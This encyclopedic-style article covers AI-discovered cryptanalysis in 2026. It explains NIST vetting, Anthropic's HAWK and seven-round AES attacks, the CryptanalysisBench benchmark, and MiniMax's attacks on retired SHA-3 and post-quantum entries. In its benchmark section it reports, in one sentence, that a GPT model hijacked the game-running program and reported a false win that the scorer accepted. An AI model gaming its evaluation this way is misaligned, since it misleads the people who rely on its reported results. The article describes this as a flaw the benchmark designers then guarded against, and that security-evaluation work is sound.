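# MiniMax's AI-discovered cryptographic attacks of November 2026: publication, reception and significance

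## How cryptographic designs are vetted and what counts as breaking one

On 20 November 2026 the Chinese AI company MiniMax published a set of attacks on cryptographic designs, with eight technical reports and code that carries out the attacks. An unreleased language model that MiniMax calls MIM (MiniMax's Internal Model) found them. The work is cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in cryptographic designs themselves rather than the use of stolen passwords or faulty products. MIM's targets were old competition entries, recent designs from research papers and public challenge problems, not the standards that protect everyday messages and payments. The importance of each attack therefore depends a good deal on its target and on how hard people had already tried to break it.

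MiniMax is a Shanghai-based developer that was founded around 2022 and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its products include the coding agent MiniMax Code and M3, an open-weight language model (one that anyone can download and run). Both appear in The Decoder's *minimax m3 open weight model with a million token context*.

### Four kinds of design

A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble data in blocks of a fixed size, and anyone with the key can unscramble them. Its designers promise that an attacker without the key can do no better than try every key in turn, even after choosing many inputs and seeing the outputs. The best-known block cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), works on 128-bit blocks with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. It gets its strength from repeating a scrambling step, called a round. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard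 (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2000) describes 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the key length, each using different key material. A related kind of design, authenticated encryption, adds a short tag that lets the recipient detect tampering. An attacker can then also aim for a forgery, which is a message that passes the check even though it was made without the key.

A hash function takes a message of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, without using a key. Programmers use hash functions in signing documents, protecting passwords and detecting tampering, and Indesteege (2010) notes that this range of uses earned them the nickname "Swiss army knives of cryptography". Chang, Perlner and colleagues (2012), in *Third-Round Report of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition*, treat two requirements as central. It should be very hard to find two different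 messages with the same output (a collision), and very hard to find a message that produces a given output. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible messages than outputs, so the first requirement is only that nobody can find one.

A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check who signed a message and whether it has been altered since. Only the holder of the matching secret key should be able to produce a valid signature, even if others have collected many genuine ones. An attacker who works out the secret key, or an equivalent one, has achieved a key recovery, which is worse than a single forgery because the attacker can then sign any message.

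A key-exchange scheme lets two parties agree on a shared secret over a line that others can read. In most modern schemes, one side publishes a public key, the other side uses it to wrap a fresh secret, and only the first side can unwrap it. The two then use that secret as the key for ordinary encryption. An eavesdropper should learn nothing about the secret. A stricter requirement is that this holds even for an attacker who can send the recipient doctored messages and see the results of unwrapping them. A large quantum computer would break the signature and key-exchange schemes that the internet has long relied on, so cryptographers have spent the past decade working on post-quantum schemes, which are designed to resist such a computer.

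### How a NIST competition works

Nobody can prove that a practical cipher or hash function is secure. Existing proofs show only that a design is secure if some component of it is, and the component still has to be trusted. Chang and colleagues reported that all five finalists in the hash-function competition had proofs of this sort, and that the proofs ruled out only attacks that ignore how the components work internally. Cryptographers instead rely on a record of failed attempts to break a design, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public competitions to produce.

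NIST starts with a call for entries that sets out its requirements. Anyone may enter by submitting a written specification, a security analysis by the designers, and reference code, which is the official program that shows how the scheme works. NIST posts the entries that qualify. Outside researchers then spend months or years trying to break them, and argue over the results at conferences and on a public mailing list. NIST drops the weaker entries and opens another round on the rest, sometimes letting designers make small repairs first. It eventually picks one or more winners and standardizes them after another period of public comment. The process relies heavily on outsiders. Chang and colleagues wrote that NIST's choice of a hash function "rested almost entirely on the generous contributions of time and effort" of the cryptographic community.

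The AES competition set the pattern for vetting cryptographic designs. According to NIST's *AES Development*, the formal call went out in September 1997 and the standard was finished in November 2001. Fifteen candidates entered the first round in August 1998. *Status Report on the First Round of the Development* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) lists major attacks on five of them, which were also among the slowest. NIST kept five others as finalists, gave the public until May 2000 to attack them, and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, by the cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

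Three more competitions have followed the same model.

| Competition | Looking for | Call to choice | Entries | Shortlists | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Block cipher | 1997–2000 | 15 accepted | 5 | Rijndael |
| SHA-3 | Hash function | 2007–2012 | 64, of which 51 accepted | 14, then 5 | Keccak |
| Lightweight | Authenticated encryption and hashing for small devices | 2018–2023 | 57, of which 56 accepted | 32, then 10 | Ascon |
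| Post-quantum | Signatures and key exchange | 2016, still running | 69 | 26, then 15 | Several, including the signature scheme CRYSTALS-Dilithium |

The lightweight competition was for algorithms that could run on devices with little power or memory. Help Net Security's *NIST finalizes lightweight cryptography standard for small devices* mentions home appliances, toll registers and medical implants as examples. NIST published the resulting standard on 13 August 2025, more than two years after choosing Ascon.

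The post-quantum process is messier. Some entries merged during the competition. Alagic, Alperin-Sheriff and colleagues (2019), in *Status Report on the First Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*, list 26 second-round schemes, including ROLLO, which combined LOCKER with two other earlier entries. In its *Third Round Status Report*, NIST recommended Dilithium as the main signature scheme, sent four key-exchange schemes on to a fourth round and announced a new call for signatures, which became a separate contest. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2024), in *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*, name the 14 candidates that reached the second round of that contest, including HAWK.

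### What counts as a break

Cryptanalysts measure an attack by the number of basic operations it needs. A scheme offers 128 bits of security if the best attack on it takes about 2^128 operations. A million machines that each perform a billion operations a second would finish 2^64 operations (about 1.8 × 10^19) in roughly five hours, but 2^128 operations (about 3.4 × 10^38) would take them some 10^16 years, several hundred thousand times the age of the universe. This difference matters particularly for hash functions, because finding a collision (two inputs with the same output) by brute force takes only the square root of the work of finding an input that matches a given output. A hash function with a 128-bit output therefore yields collisions after about 2^64 operations, however good its design.

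A theoretical attack beats the designers' security claim on paper but needs too much computation to run. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026), a benchmark in which AI models try to attack schemes from the four NIST competitions, gives the example of an attack that takes 2^90 operations on a scheme whose designers claimed 2^128. The million machines would need about 39,000 years to run it. Since nobody can run such an attack, other cryptographers have to check the derivation and the estimated number of operations by hand.

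Theoretical attacks can still have large consequences. One on SHA-1, then the US government's standard hash function, caused enough alarm to help bring about the SHA-3 competition, although no one had yet produced a collision. Song (2021), in *Cryptanalysis of Keccak*, dates the theoretical attacks to 2005 and the first real collision to 2017. Other theoretical attacks matter very little. Cryptographers who catalogued the attacks on SHA-3 entries graded them by colour. The scale in The SHA-3 Zoo's *Cryptanalysis Categories* runs from attacks that take barely less work than brute force, "of lesser relevance", to attacks with a worked practical example.

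Researchers often cannot break the full design, so they attack a reduced-round version, which is the same cipher with fewer of its repeated mixing steps. Nechvatal and colleagues were ambivalent about what such results mean. Strictly, a cipher with fewer rounds is a different cipher, and a design could be secure with n rounds even if it can be broken with n − 1. But cryptanalysts build on each other's partial attacks, and attacks never get worse over time.

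In 2000 the best reported attack on five rounds of AES took about 2^40 operations. In July 2026 Fluri and colleagues gave a best figure of about 2^16, which a laptop finishes almost instantly. For six rounds the number had fallen only from 2^44 to about 2^40, and for seven from 2^120 to roughly 2^100, which is still infeasible. AES has at least ten rounds. A reduced-round attack may therefore be quick to run without threatening the full cipher, because each extra round can multiply the work enormously. A design's security margin is the fraction of its rounds that nobody has managed to attack. Keccak had a margin of 79% when NIST chose it, since the best comparable attack reached five of its 24 rounds.

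Most people call a scheme "broken" when there is a practical attack on it at full parameters. This means someone has run a program to completion against the complete scheme, on real hardware, and obtained a collision, a forgery or a key. Anyone with the proof-of-concept code can repeat the attack, so there is no need to argue over estimates of the computation required. What the attacker needed at the start still matters. Some attacks need only the public key, while others need the victim to decrypt doctored messages or encrypt a vast number of chosen ones. DES, the predecessor of AES, had a known attack that required 2^43 matched pairs of plaintext and ciphertext under a single key. The attack needed only a modest amount of computing by modern standards, but Nechvatal and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had carried it out.

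A challenge instance is a published puzzle of known size, built on one of the hard mathematical problems that public-key schemes depend on. The sizes range from small to well beyond what anyone can solve. Solving one breaks no scheme in use, since real schemes normally use the same problem at a much larger size. Researchers use record solutions to measure how quickly the work grows with size and how much solving programs have improved. Designers need these measurements to decide how large the problem should be in a real scheme.

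Some findings are bugs in the reference code, the official program for a design. If an indexing error makes that program skip part of a message, two messages that differ only in the skipped part get the same output, which is a collision. It can be reproduced with the official program but not with one that follows the specification. Fluri and colleagues count such results separately because they "break a codebase, not the primitive", where a primitive is a basic building block such as a cipher or a hash function. The distinction is not always clear, because the same researchers also found specifications so loose that a programmer could follow them faithfully and still produce something insecure. In those cases the designers share the blame. Reviews have not always concentrated on the code. In the first AES round, for example, NIST tested the submitters' C programs mainly for speed. A bug in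 reference code still matters, especially if other programmers have copied the code, but it can be fixed by correcting the program, without a new design.

MiniMax's release mixes practical breaks, a reduced-round result, solved challenges and code bugs, so a count of "broken schemes" would not mean much on its own.

### Why survival counts, and when it counts for less

Breaking a prominent design makes a cryptographer's reputation, so a prominent design that remains unbroken for years has probably resisted serious effort. After four years of public analysis, no attack had come close to breaking the core security properties of any of the five SHA-3 finalists, which reassured Chang and colleagues about the process as well as the designs. The longer record is also encouraging, at least for one of the two properties. In *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions*, Electric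 Coin Co. reports finding only one widely studied hash function, Snefru from 1989–90, that had ever been broken by an attack that finds a message to fit a given output.

Collision resistance has a worse record, as both MD5 and SHA-1 lost it after coming into wide use. Reaching a late round of evaluation doesn't prove a design secure either. The key-exchange scheme SIKE reached the fourth round of the post-quantum process before researchers found a practical key-recovery attack. Survival is fallible evidence of security, and its strength depends on how many capable people have tried to break the design.

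For designs that NIST dropped early, that number can be very small. Nechvatal and colleagues recorded in 1999 that the agency had received no comments on the security of some AES candidates, and they warned against treating non-selection as a judgement on a design's quality. Attention was uneven even among the SHA-3 finalists, and JH was analysed in relatively little depth. Chang and colleagues pointed out that a hash function may seem to have a large security margin simply because few cryptanalysts have studied it.

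The entries eliminated in the first SHA-3 round had even less time to be studied. NIST cut 37 of the 51 in July 2009, about seven months after the round began, and researchers then had every reason to work on the remaining 14. The SHA-3 Zoo lists no attack of any kind against eight of the 37, but it doesn't show whether those designs are strong or whether nobody examined them closely. Fluri and colleagues think it plausible that practical attacks on such designs exist and no one has looked for them, or that techniques invented since would now succeed.

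NIST eliminated Waterfall and Blender, two of the SHA-3 entries that MIM attacked, in that first round. The Zoo already lists collision attacks against both, so reviewers had found reasons to distrust them long before MIM's attacks. A first practical attack on such a design, seventeen years after NIST dropped it, is weaker evidence of an attacker's skill than the same result against a finalist would be.

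## July 2026: Anthropic's attacks on HAWK and reduced-round AES, and a benchmark for AI cryptanalysis

On 28 July 2026, four months before MiniMax's release, the US company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two attacks that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that was still in contention at NIST and had far better prospects than Waterfall or Blender. The other was on a version of AES with seven rounds instead of ten. Anthropic had also helped to build CryptanalysisBench, which was released at the same time and gave others a common set of targets.

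### HAWK and the missing symmetry

NIST called for additional signature schemes in 2022. According to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, HAWK and eight other schemes advanced to the third round after 18 months of evaluation. HAWK was the only one of the nine based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

HAWK starts from a simple lattice, the grid of points with whole-number coordinates. The secret key is a transformation that disguises this grid, and the public key describes the disguised version. Anyone who can undo the disguise can forge the owner's signatures. Recognising a familiar lattice in disguise is called the lattice isomorphism problem, and HAWK's designers assumed that it is very hard even for a quantum computer. If they were right, users would get fast signing and small keys.

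Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already shown that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of HAWK's lattice could halve the scheme's number of security bits. Pulles is one of HAWK's designers. Nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry, and the two presented their work as grounds for confidence in HAWK's security assumption. NIST was also fairly reassured. It wrote in its second-round report that earlier attack techniques did not seem to apply to the number systems HAWK uses, though it asked for more analysis.

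Straznickas and Weis write in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that, as far as they knew, earlier attacks on this kind of lattice had used only one symmetry of the underlying number system, complex conjugation. Mythos Preview tried a different one and showed that it can be used to recover the secret key from the public key. Much of the rest of the attack already existed, including van Gent and Pulles's method and an algorithm by Léo Ducas, another of HAWK's designers.

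Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The halving refers to the number of dimensions in the lattice an attacker has to search for very short vectors to recover a key. The work required grows exponentially with that number. HAWK's designers had assumed an attacker would need 452 dimensions for HAWK-512 and 940 for HAWK-1024, the two sizes they proposed for real use. The new attack needs 257 and 513.

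Under the designers' model, which counts logic-gate operations, Straznickas and Weis prove that the attack takes at most 2^108 operations for the smaller size, down from 2^150, and at most 2^182 for the larger, down from 2^288. These bounds lower the exponents by well under half. If lattice algorithms behave as cryptographers usually assume, the totals are about 2^81 and 2^147, and the exponents are nearly halved.

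The attack is still theoretical against both of these sizes. The million machines that would finish 2^64 operations in about five hours would need about ten billion years for 2^108. They would finish 2^81 in under 80 years if memory were not a constraint, which is uncomfortably close to practical for a signature standard that people would expect to use for decades.

The attack is practical against HAWK-256, a small challenge version that HAWK's designers had also published. Anthropic says the attack reduces the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38. Straznickas and Weis recovered two HAWK-256 secret keys in a few hours each on one 96-core server, and confirmed that the official HAWK program accepted signatures made with the recovered keys. The Hacker News (2026) gives an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes for the code Anthropic released. MiniMax later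 reported a faster run by MIM on the same problem.

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, and gave partners in the US government and industry copies before publication. It published the attack on 28 July and announced it on NIST's public mailing list the same day. The next day, the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the contest, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists it as withdrawn. The designers could have restored the original security by doubling the size of the keys, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and with larger keys it would no longer have been competitive.

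The people closest to the scheme were impressed by the model, but with reservations. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that only "one modest step" had been missing. Ducas adds that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) takes a different route. It describes an algorithm that would be far more damaging because its running time would not grow exponentially, but the algorithm depends on four unproved assumptions about numbers.

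HAWK might therefore have been broken without AI. But although van Gent and Pulles had published their half of the attack in 2025, no specialist found the other half before Mythos did. HAWK had also passed two rounds of expert review.

### Seven rounds of AES

AES has had far more scrutiny than HAWK, and the advance on it was much smaller. Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean published the best earlier attack on seven rounds, at the data requirement Anthropic's researchers used, in 2013. It is a meet-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker prepares an enormous table of patterns that the middle rounds can produce, guesses part of the key to undo the outer rounds, and checks whether the result is in the table. It requires guessing nine bytes of key material and takes about 2^99 operations.

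Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, describe how Mythos Preview removed one of the nine guesses. A byte has 256 possible values, so not having to guess it cuts the number of combinations to try by a factor of 256. The model used a new way of labelling the patterns in the table, which it called a Möbius bridge. The labels are the same whatever the value of the missing byte. At first, the extra work of computing them cancelled the saving, but the model then found several shortcuts. The final attack takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 operations, depending on how one counts them, which makes it roughly 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 attack.

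The attack does not threaten the full cipher. Even against seven rounds, it would take an impossible amount of computing, and the victim would have to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice under a single key. At a million billion messages a second, the encryption alone would take more than a billion years.

The faster attack doesn't reduce the number of messages needed, and Nasr and Carlini accept that it is no improvement by the usual measure, which is the largest of an attack's data, time and memory requirements. They also describe a variant that balances the three and lowers the largest from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5.

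*The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) appeared on a public archive of cryptography papers on 29 July, one day after Anthropic's announcement. It also improves on the 2013 attack and exploits the same algebraic operation inside AES. The researchers could hardly have developed its several new techniques in a day, so they very probably started before they could have seen Anthropic's result. As with HAWK, the model seems to have reached its result slightly before people who were already working towards a similar one.

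Anthropic also mentioned results that it had not finished checking. The most striking was an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices that appears in an international standard. The best published attack on that many rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages, whereas Mythos Preview's needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent. Neither attack works on the full cipher.

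### What the model did and what people did

Both results cost about $100,000 in model usage, at the prices Anthropic charges customers. For HAWK, one researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, worked with the model for a week. Several copies of Mythos Preview worked in parallel, with access to published papers and mathematical software, while the researcher mostly gave advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Two copies explored what became the key idea. One rejected it as infeasible, the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours.

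Straznickas and Weis say that most of the mathematical discoveries in their paper were AI-assisted, and that they mainly directed, organized and verified the work. They thank HAWK's designers for helping them properly credit earlier researchers, which they say is harder when an AI has been involved. This is a real difficulty here because the attack uses so many existing components.

The AES attack needed less guidance, although Claude had to be pushed into trying. It ended its first runs by reporting that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher. The researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve" and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own working set-up to search for new ideas and made some progress on six rounds. The researcher asked why it didn't attempt seven rounds.

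Over the next three days the researcher sent only three more substantive messages, telling the model to stop looking for simple attacks, to stick with AES when it leaned towards switching to another cipher, and to find something worth publishing. Willison (2026), a software developer, thought these prompts, spelling mistakes included, were the best part of Anthropic's article.

None of the messages contains a cryptographic idea, but they determined which problem the model worked on and kept it from giving up, so the researcher's persistence mattered. Anthropic also published an account of the model's reasoning during the discovery. Anthropic (2026) says the account is a rewritten version that keeps every action the model took but summarizes the programs it ran and the output it saw.

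Most of the human work came afterwards. The model needed about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They were not experts in cryptography, and spent several hundred hours learning enough to check the claims and write the paper. Since nobody can run an attack of 2^89 operations, Nasr and Carlini tested it in pieces:

- They ran the whole attack on a miniature version of AES with 24-bit keys, and recovered all eight of the keys they tried.
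- They ran it on real seven-round AES-128, but let the program use its knowledge of the key in two places where an honest attacker would face an impossible amount of work. It recovered 50 keys out of 50.
- They timed the main components of the old and new attacks on the same machine. The new one came out about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published, but only about 115 times faster once they had given the older attack the benefit of their own optimizations.
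- They proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that false matches are extremely rare for full-length labels. The attack uses shortened labels, so for those they had to rely on measurements.

They also showed a draft to outside cryptographers, including Derbez and Jean. A mistake in the central idea is therefore unlikely. The exact speed-up is less certain. Judging by the timings, part of it seems to come from careful programming that would also have helped the older attack.

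Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, discussed this difference on 29 July. The HAWK attack is easy to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. The AES attack exists only on paper, and Green was not sure how much of the speed-up would remain once all the details were worked out. Computer-checked proofs can help in such cases, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem being proved is the one that matters.

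Green had found in his own research that models were good at producing real results and even better at producing convincing false ones. He concluded that "verifiability is now the bottleneck", and Anthropic's experience with AES supports his conclusion.

Green considered the HAWK result much more important than the AES one, since HAWK had had a real chance of becoming a standard. He saw no fundamentally new mathematics in either attack. The HAWK result worried him because the model had succeeded by applying well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it. He expected ciphers such as AES to hold up better than public-key schemes, because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. Public-key schemes need mathematical problems with a convenient structure, and cryptographers have found only a few.

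### CryptanalysisBench

CryptanalysisBench avoids the checking problem by accepting only attacks that run. It would give no credit for the AES attack, however sound the reasoning. Fluri and colleagues assembled 191 tasks in three groups:

- **Tier 1** has 49 schemes with known practical attacks. All but two are NIST entries.
- **Tier 2** has 135 schemes for which the researchers had found no published attack that was fast enough to qualify for Tier 1. Models try each one at full strength and in three weakened versions.
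- **The challenge set** has seven ciphers of the kind that real products use, including AES and ChaCha. Models face versions with fewer rounds, which cryptographers can break on paper but not in practice. The paper often counts these seven as part of Tier 2, which brings that tier to 142.

Each task is a game between two programs. One holds the secret keys and answers only the requests the rules allow an attacker to make. The AI model works in a separate environment, where it can read the scheme's source code. It chooses a goal, such as recovering the key or forging a message, and has two hours to write a program that achieves it. The benchmark then runs this program against fresh secrets for up to two more hours and checks the answer.

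In games where the attacker has to produce a key, a forgery or a collision, the answer is either right or wrong. In other games the attacker has to tell which of two messages the scheme encrypted, and guessing would be right half the time. The program therefore has to win at least 17 out of 20 of these games, which guessing would achieve about 0.1% of the time.

This settles whether an attack works, as long as the model cannot tamper with the scoring. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program that ran the game and reported a false victory, which the scorer accepted. Fluri and colleagues also let models use the internet to install software but not to look up the target, and checked the logs afterwards for violations.

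They tested five models, with two attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, GPT-5.5 is from OpenAI and the other three are from Anthropic. They could not test two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, because the models' safeguards blocked the work.

| Model | Tier 1 schemes broken (of 49) | Tier 2 schemes broken at full strength (of 135) | Tier 2 schemes broken in at least one version |
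|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 6 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 8 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 9 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 10 | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 12 | 61 |

Where press reports give 6 to 12 successes in Tier 2, that is the range of individual models' scores at full strength. The models often broke the same schemes, so together they broke only 14. Ten of these breaks exploit bugs in the reference code, and two exploit gaps in the written specification. Blender, which MIM later attacked, is one of the ten. Mythos 5 also broke a weakened version of Waterfall, another of MIM's targets.

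Only two schemes were broken at full strength because of a flaw in their design. One was SpoC, an entry in the lightweight competition. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently discovered that its poor handling of empty messages exposes the whole 128-bit key after two requests. Earlier researchers had published nothing close to this. The other was KINDI, a post-quantum key-exchange scheme. Its designers left out a standard safety check because they had a proof that the scheme was secure without it, but Mythos 5 found an attack that shows the proof is wrong. Both attacks are new, though both schemes had already lost their competitions.

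The Tier 1 scores are harder to interpret, because a model may remember a published attack. Fluri and colleagues included one scheme, AIMer, for which an efficient attack appeared only in May 2026, after the models' disclosed training cut-offs. Some models broke AIMer with simpler methods when they could collect plenty of data, but none reproduced the more powerful published attack.

However, the models often failed for reasons other than not knowing the attack. Mythos 5's Tier 1 score rose only from 42 to 44 when the researchers gave it documents describing the known attacks, but to 47 when they instead gave it 16 hours per task. In most of the tasks across the whole benchmark that it solved only in the longer run, it had already spotted the weakness in the shorter run but needed more time to write or run the attack. The longer run also raised its full-strength score in Tier 2 from 12 to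 21, but most of the additional breaks again exploited faults in the code.

Three of the paper's eight authors work at Anthropic, including Nasr and Carlini, and the company provided access to Mythos 5. The researchers also used Claude Opus 4.8 to design many of the weakened versions. Anthropic had little room to favor its own models in the scoring, because the other five authors are at universities and a model must produce a working program to pass. It is harder to rule out that Anthropic influenced the choice of tasks.

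The security writer Bruce Schneier welcomed the benchmark on the day it appeared. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) wrote, "Still early results, but this is definitely something to watch." He also wrote that Anthropic had used the benchmark to find the HAWK and AES attacks, but Anthropic describes those as separate research projects. The rise in Tier 1 scores across successive Claude models supports his advice to keep watching. Sonnet 4.5 broke 9 schemes, Opus 4.6 broke 30 and Mythos 5 broke 42.

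## What MiniMax's model broke

MiniMax ran MIM on Tier 2 of CryptanalysisBench, which contains the schemes for which Fluri and colleagues had found no fast published attack. It then ran MIM on newer designs from conferences and other competitions. MiniMax reports practical attacks on four old NIST candidates, more than a dozen bugs in reference code, and attacks on several of the newer designs. It also used MIM to set records on public challenge puzzles, which test how fast a solving program runs more than whether a design is sound.

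The times MiniMax gives are running times of the finished attack programs and exclude the time MIM spent finding the attacks. The 0.045 seconds for a collision is therefore not comparable with the 60 hours that Mythos Preview and a researcher spent on HAWK.

### Two hash functions from 2008

Waterfall-256 entered the SHA-3 competition in 2008. It passes a message through three internal sequences of different lengths, which repeatedly scramble one another, and combines them at the end. Its submitter conceded that it was broken and withdrew it during the first round, before NIST made its selection in July 2009. But the known collision attack was only theoretical, and according to MiniMax nobody had ever produced two messages that collide.

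MIM found collisions for every output length that Waterfall offers, in 0.045 seconds on a single processor core. A brute-force search for a collision in a secure 256-bit hash function would take about 2^128 operations, and a modern core can perform only a few hundred million in 0.045 seconds. *国产模型扎进 AI4S 深水区，几毫秒破译尘封18年密码学悬案* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, gives 3.5 milliseconds as the fastest time for a single pair. Certain patterned changes to a message don't spread through Waterfall's scrambling as they should, so an attacker has far less to search.

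Waterfall is broken by any definition, but how difficult it was to break is less clear. In July, Claude Mythos 5 had already found collisions in a weakened version, the hardest of the three in the benchmark. Fluri and colleagues had aimed for attacks on versions at that level to take between 2^60 and 2^80 operations. They did not expect such attacks to carry over to full schemes, and MIM still had to find one that worked on the full version of Waterfall. But the function had a known theoretical weakness, and another model had recently made progress in attacking the function.

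It is also unclear what MIM was given to read. MiniMax calls the Waterfall attack a "blind run" and says it used the same set-up as the benchmark, which did not let models look up their targets. 高 writes that MIM received no hints, only the reference code and public papers. If those papers included the old theoretical attack, and not just the designers' own documents, MIM had a head start over the July models.

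Blender-256, also a SHA-3 entry, stayed in the competition until NIST dropped it in July 2009. The SHA-3 Zoo lists collision attacks on Blender, so MiniMax's statement that the function's full-round collision resistance "had remained unbroken since submission" can hold only if it refers to attacks that someone has run. MIM's attack runs on one core and finds collisions in the full function in 0.36 to 2.3 seconds.

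MIM found bugs in Blender's reference code that appear on machines with 64-bit words, and then broke the design as well. The July models had beaten Blender only through the same bugs, but the benchmark gave them no reason to go further. A model wins a task as soon as its program wins one of the permitted games, by any route, and Fluri and colleagues left the bugs in the code. The July results therefore don't show whether Mythos 5 or GPT-5.5 could have broken Blender's design if the bugs had been fixed.

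### LOCKER and ROLLO-I

LOCKER and ROLLO-I are post-quantum key-exchange schemes based on error-correcting codes, which let a receiver remove noise from a message. The sender hides a secret by deliberately adding errors. The holder of the secret key can easily remove them using a hidden structure in the code, while everyone else faces a hard decoding problem.

Most schemes of this kind limit how many positions in the message contain errors. LOCKER and ROLLO instead limit the rank of the error, which is roughly the number of independent values needed to build all its entries. This makes decoding harder for older kinds of attack, so designers could use much smaller keys.

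LOCKER was a first-round entry in NIST's post-quantum process. It merged with two related schemes, LAKE and Ouroboros-R, to form ROLLO for the second round in 2019. ROLLO-I is the variant derived from LAKE. In July 2026, AI models broke both LOCKER and LAKE at full strength, but only through errors in the reference code.

The mathematics behind ROLLO had already lost much of its credibility by then. In 2020 cryptographers published two algebraic attacks, which turn the decoding problem into a large system of equations. The better one cut the estimated number of operations needed to break ROLLO-I-128 from the intended 2^128 to around 2^70. The million machines that would finish 2^64 operations in five hours would need about two weeks for that, which is far too little protection for a new standard. ROLLO's designers responded with larger parameters. NIST dropped the scheme that July, though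 it encouraged more research on the approach.

According to 高, MIM attacked the 2019 version of ROLLO-I-128, so it broke parameters that the designers had replaced because they were too weak. This is easy to miss in MiniMax's announcement, which describes ROLLO as a second-round scheme that had no practical key-recovery attack at full parameters.

MIM recovered an equivalent secret key from the public key in 5.97 seconds on a single core, using less than 2 megabytes of memory. A core performs roughly 2^34 or 2^35 operations in that time, so the attack needs tens of billions of times less work than the 2020 estimate. The weakness of the 2019 parameters explains why cryptographers had lost interest in them, but it doesn't explain an improvement of that size. A natural follow-up would be to measure how much of the gain remains against the enlarged parameters.

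MiniMax says that MIM fixed memory-handling bugs in LOCKER's reference code before solving the decoding problem, so this attack does not depend on the errors that the July models used. The attack recovered the shared secret for every parameter set in 2 seconds. 高 gives a time of 1.15 seconds for the LOCKER-I set on 12 processor threads.

The most quoted figure for LOCKER is the size of the matrix that the solver has to process, which MIM cut from 42 petabytes in the conventional approach to 58 megabytes. The number of columns fell from 572 million to 2,240. MIM exploited a symmetry in the equations, so that one solution yields several others, and eliminated unneeded unknowns before the main calculation. The ratio of about 700 million to one shows how the attack became feasible, but it is not a speed-up over an earlier working program, because nobody could have run the 42-petabyte version.

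The two results also differ in what the attacker gains. A shared secret opens only one exchange, while an equivalent secret key opens every exchange that uses the same public key, including those recorded earlier. With LOCKER the attacker would have to repeat the work for each exchange, but at 2 seconds each this is not much of an obstacle.

| Target | When it left the competition | Known weaknesses before MIM | MIM's result | Time and machine |
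|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall-256, hash function | Withdrawn by its submitter before July 2009 | Collision attack on paper; AI-found collisions in a weakened version | Collisions at every output length | 0.045 seconds, one core |
| Blender-256, hash function | July 2009 | Collision attacks on paper; bugs in the reference code | Collisions in the full function | 0.36 to 2.3 seconds, one core |
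| LOCKER, key exchange | Merged into ROLLO for the 2019 round | Bugs in the reference code; algebraic attacks on the underlying problem | Shared secret for every parameter set | 2 seconds; LOCKER-I took 1.15 seconds on 12 threads |
| ROLLO-I-128 (2019 version), key exchange | July 2020 | Algebraic attacks on paper, after which the designers enlarged the parameters | Equivalent secret key | 5.97 seconds, one core |

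All four attacks are practical at full parameters, and the designs they broke had already failed in competition. Cryptographers had published reasons to doubt each design, or the problem it was based on, long before MIM attacked it.

### Bugs in the reference code

MiniMax also says that MIM found and exploited more than a dozen unreported bugs in Tier 2 reference code, and names ten affected schemes. The simplest bug is an "&" typed in place of "&&" in the code for DRS, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST dropped after the first round of its post-quantum standardization process.

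In the programming language C, "&&" and "&" both mean "and", but "&&" tests whether two conditions both hold, while "&" compares two numbers bit by bit. C treats 0 as false and any other number as true, so "1 && 2" is true, but "1 & 2" is 0, which is false. Using the wrong symbol can make a test give the wrong answer. The error was in the DRS program's signature check, and MIM used it to get forgeries accepted for every parameter set. The attack took 0.1 to 0.8 seconds and needed only the public key.

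MiniMax describes two other bugs in some detail. Both are in schemes that reached the second post-quantum round:

- **RQC-128** leaked information through the way its program generated random values. MIM used the leak to recover the original message from a ciphertext in 0.41 seconds.
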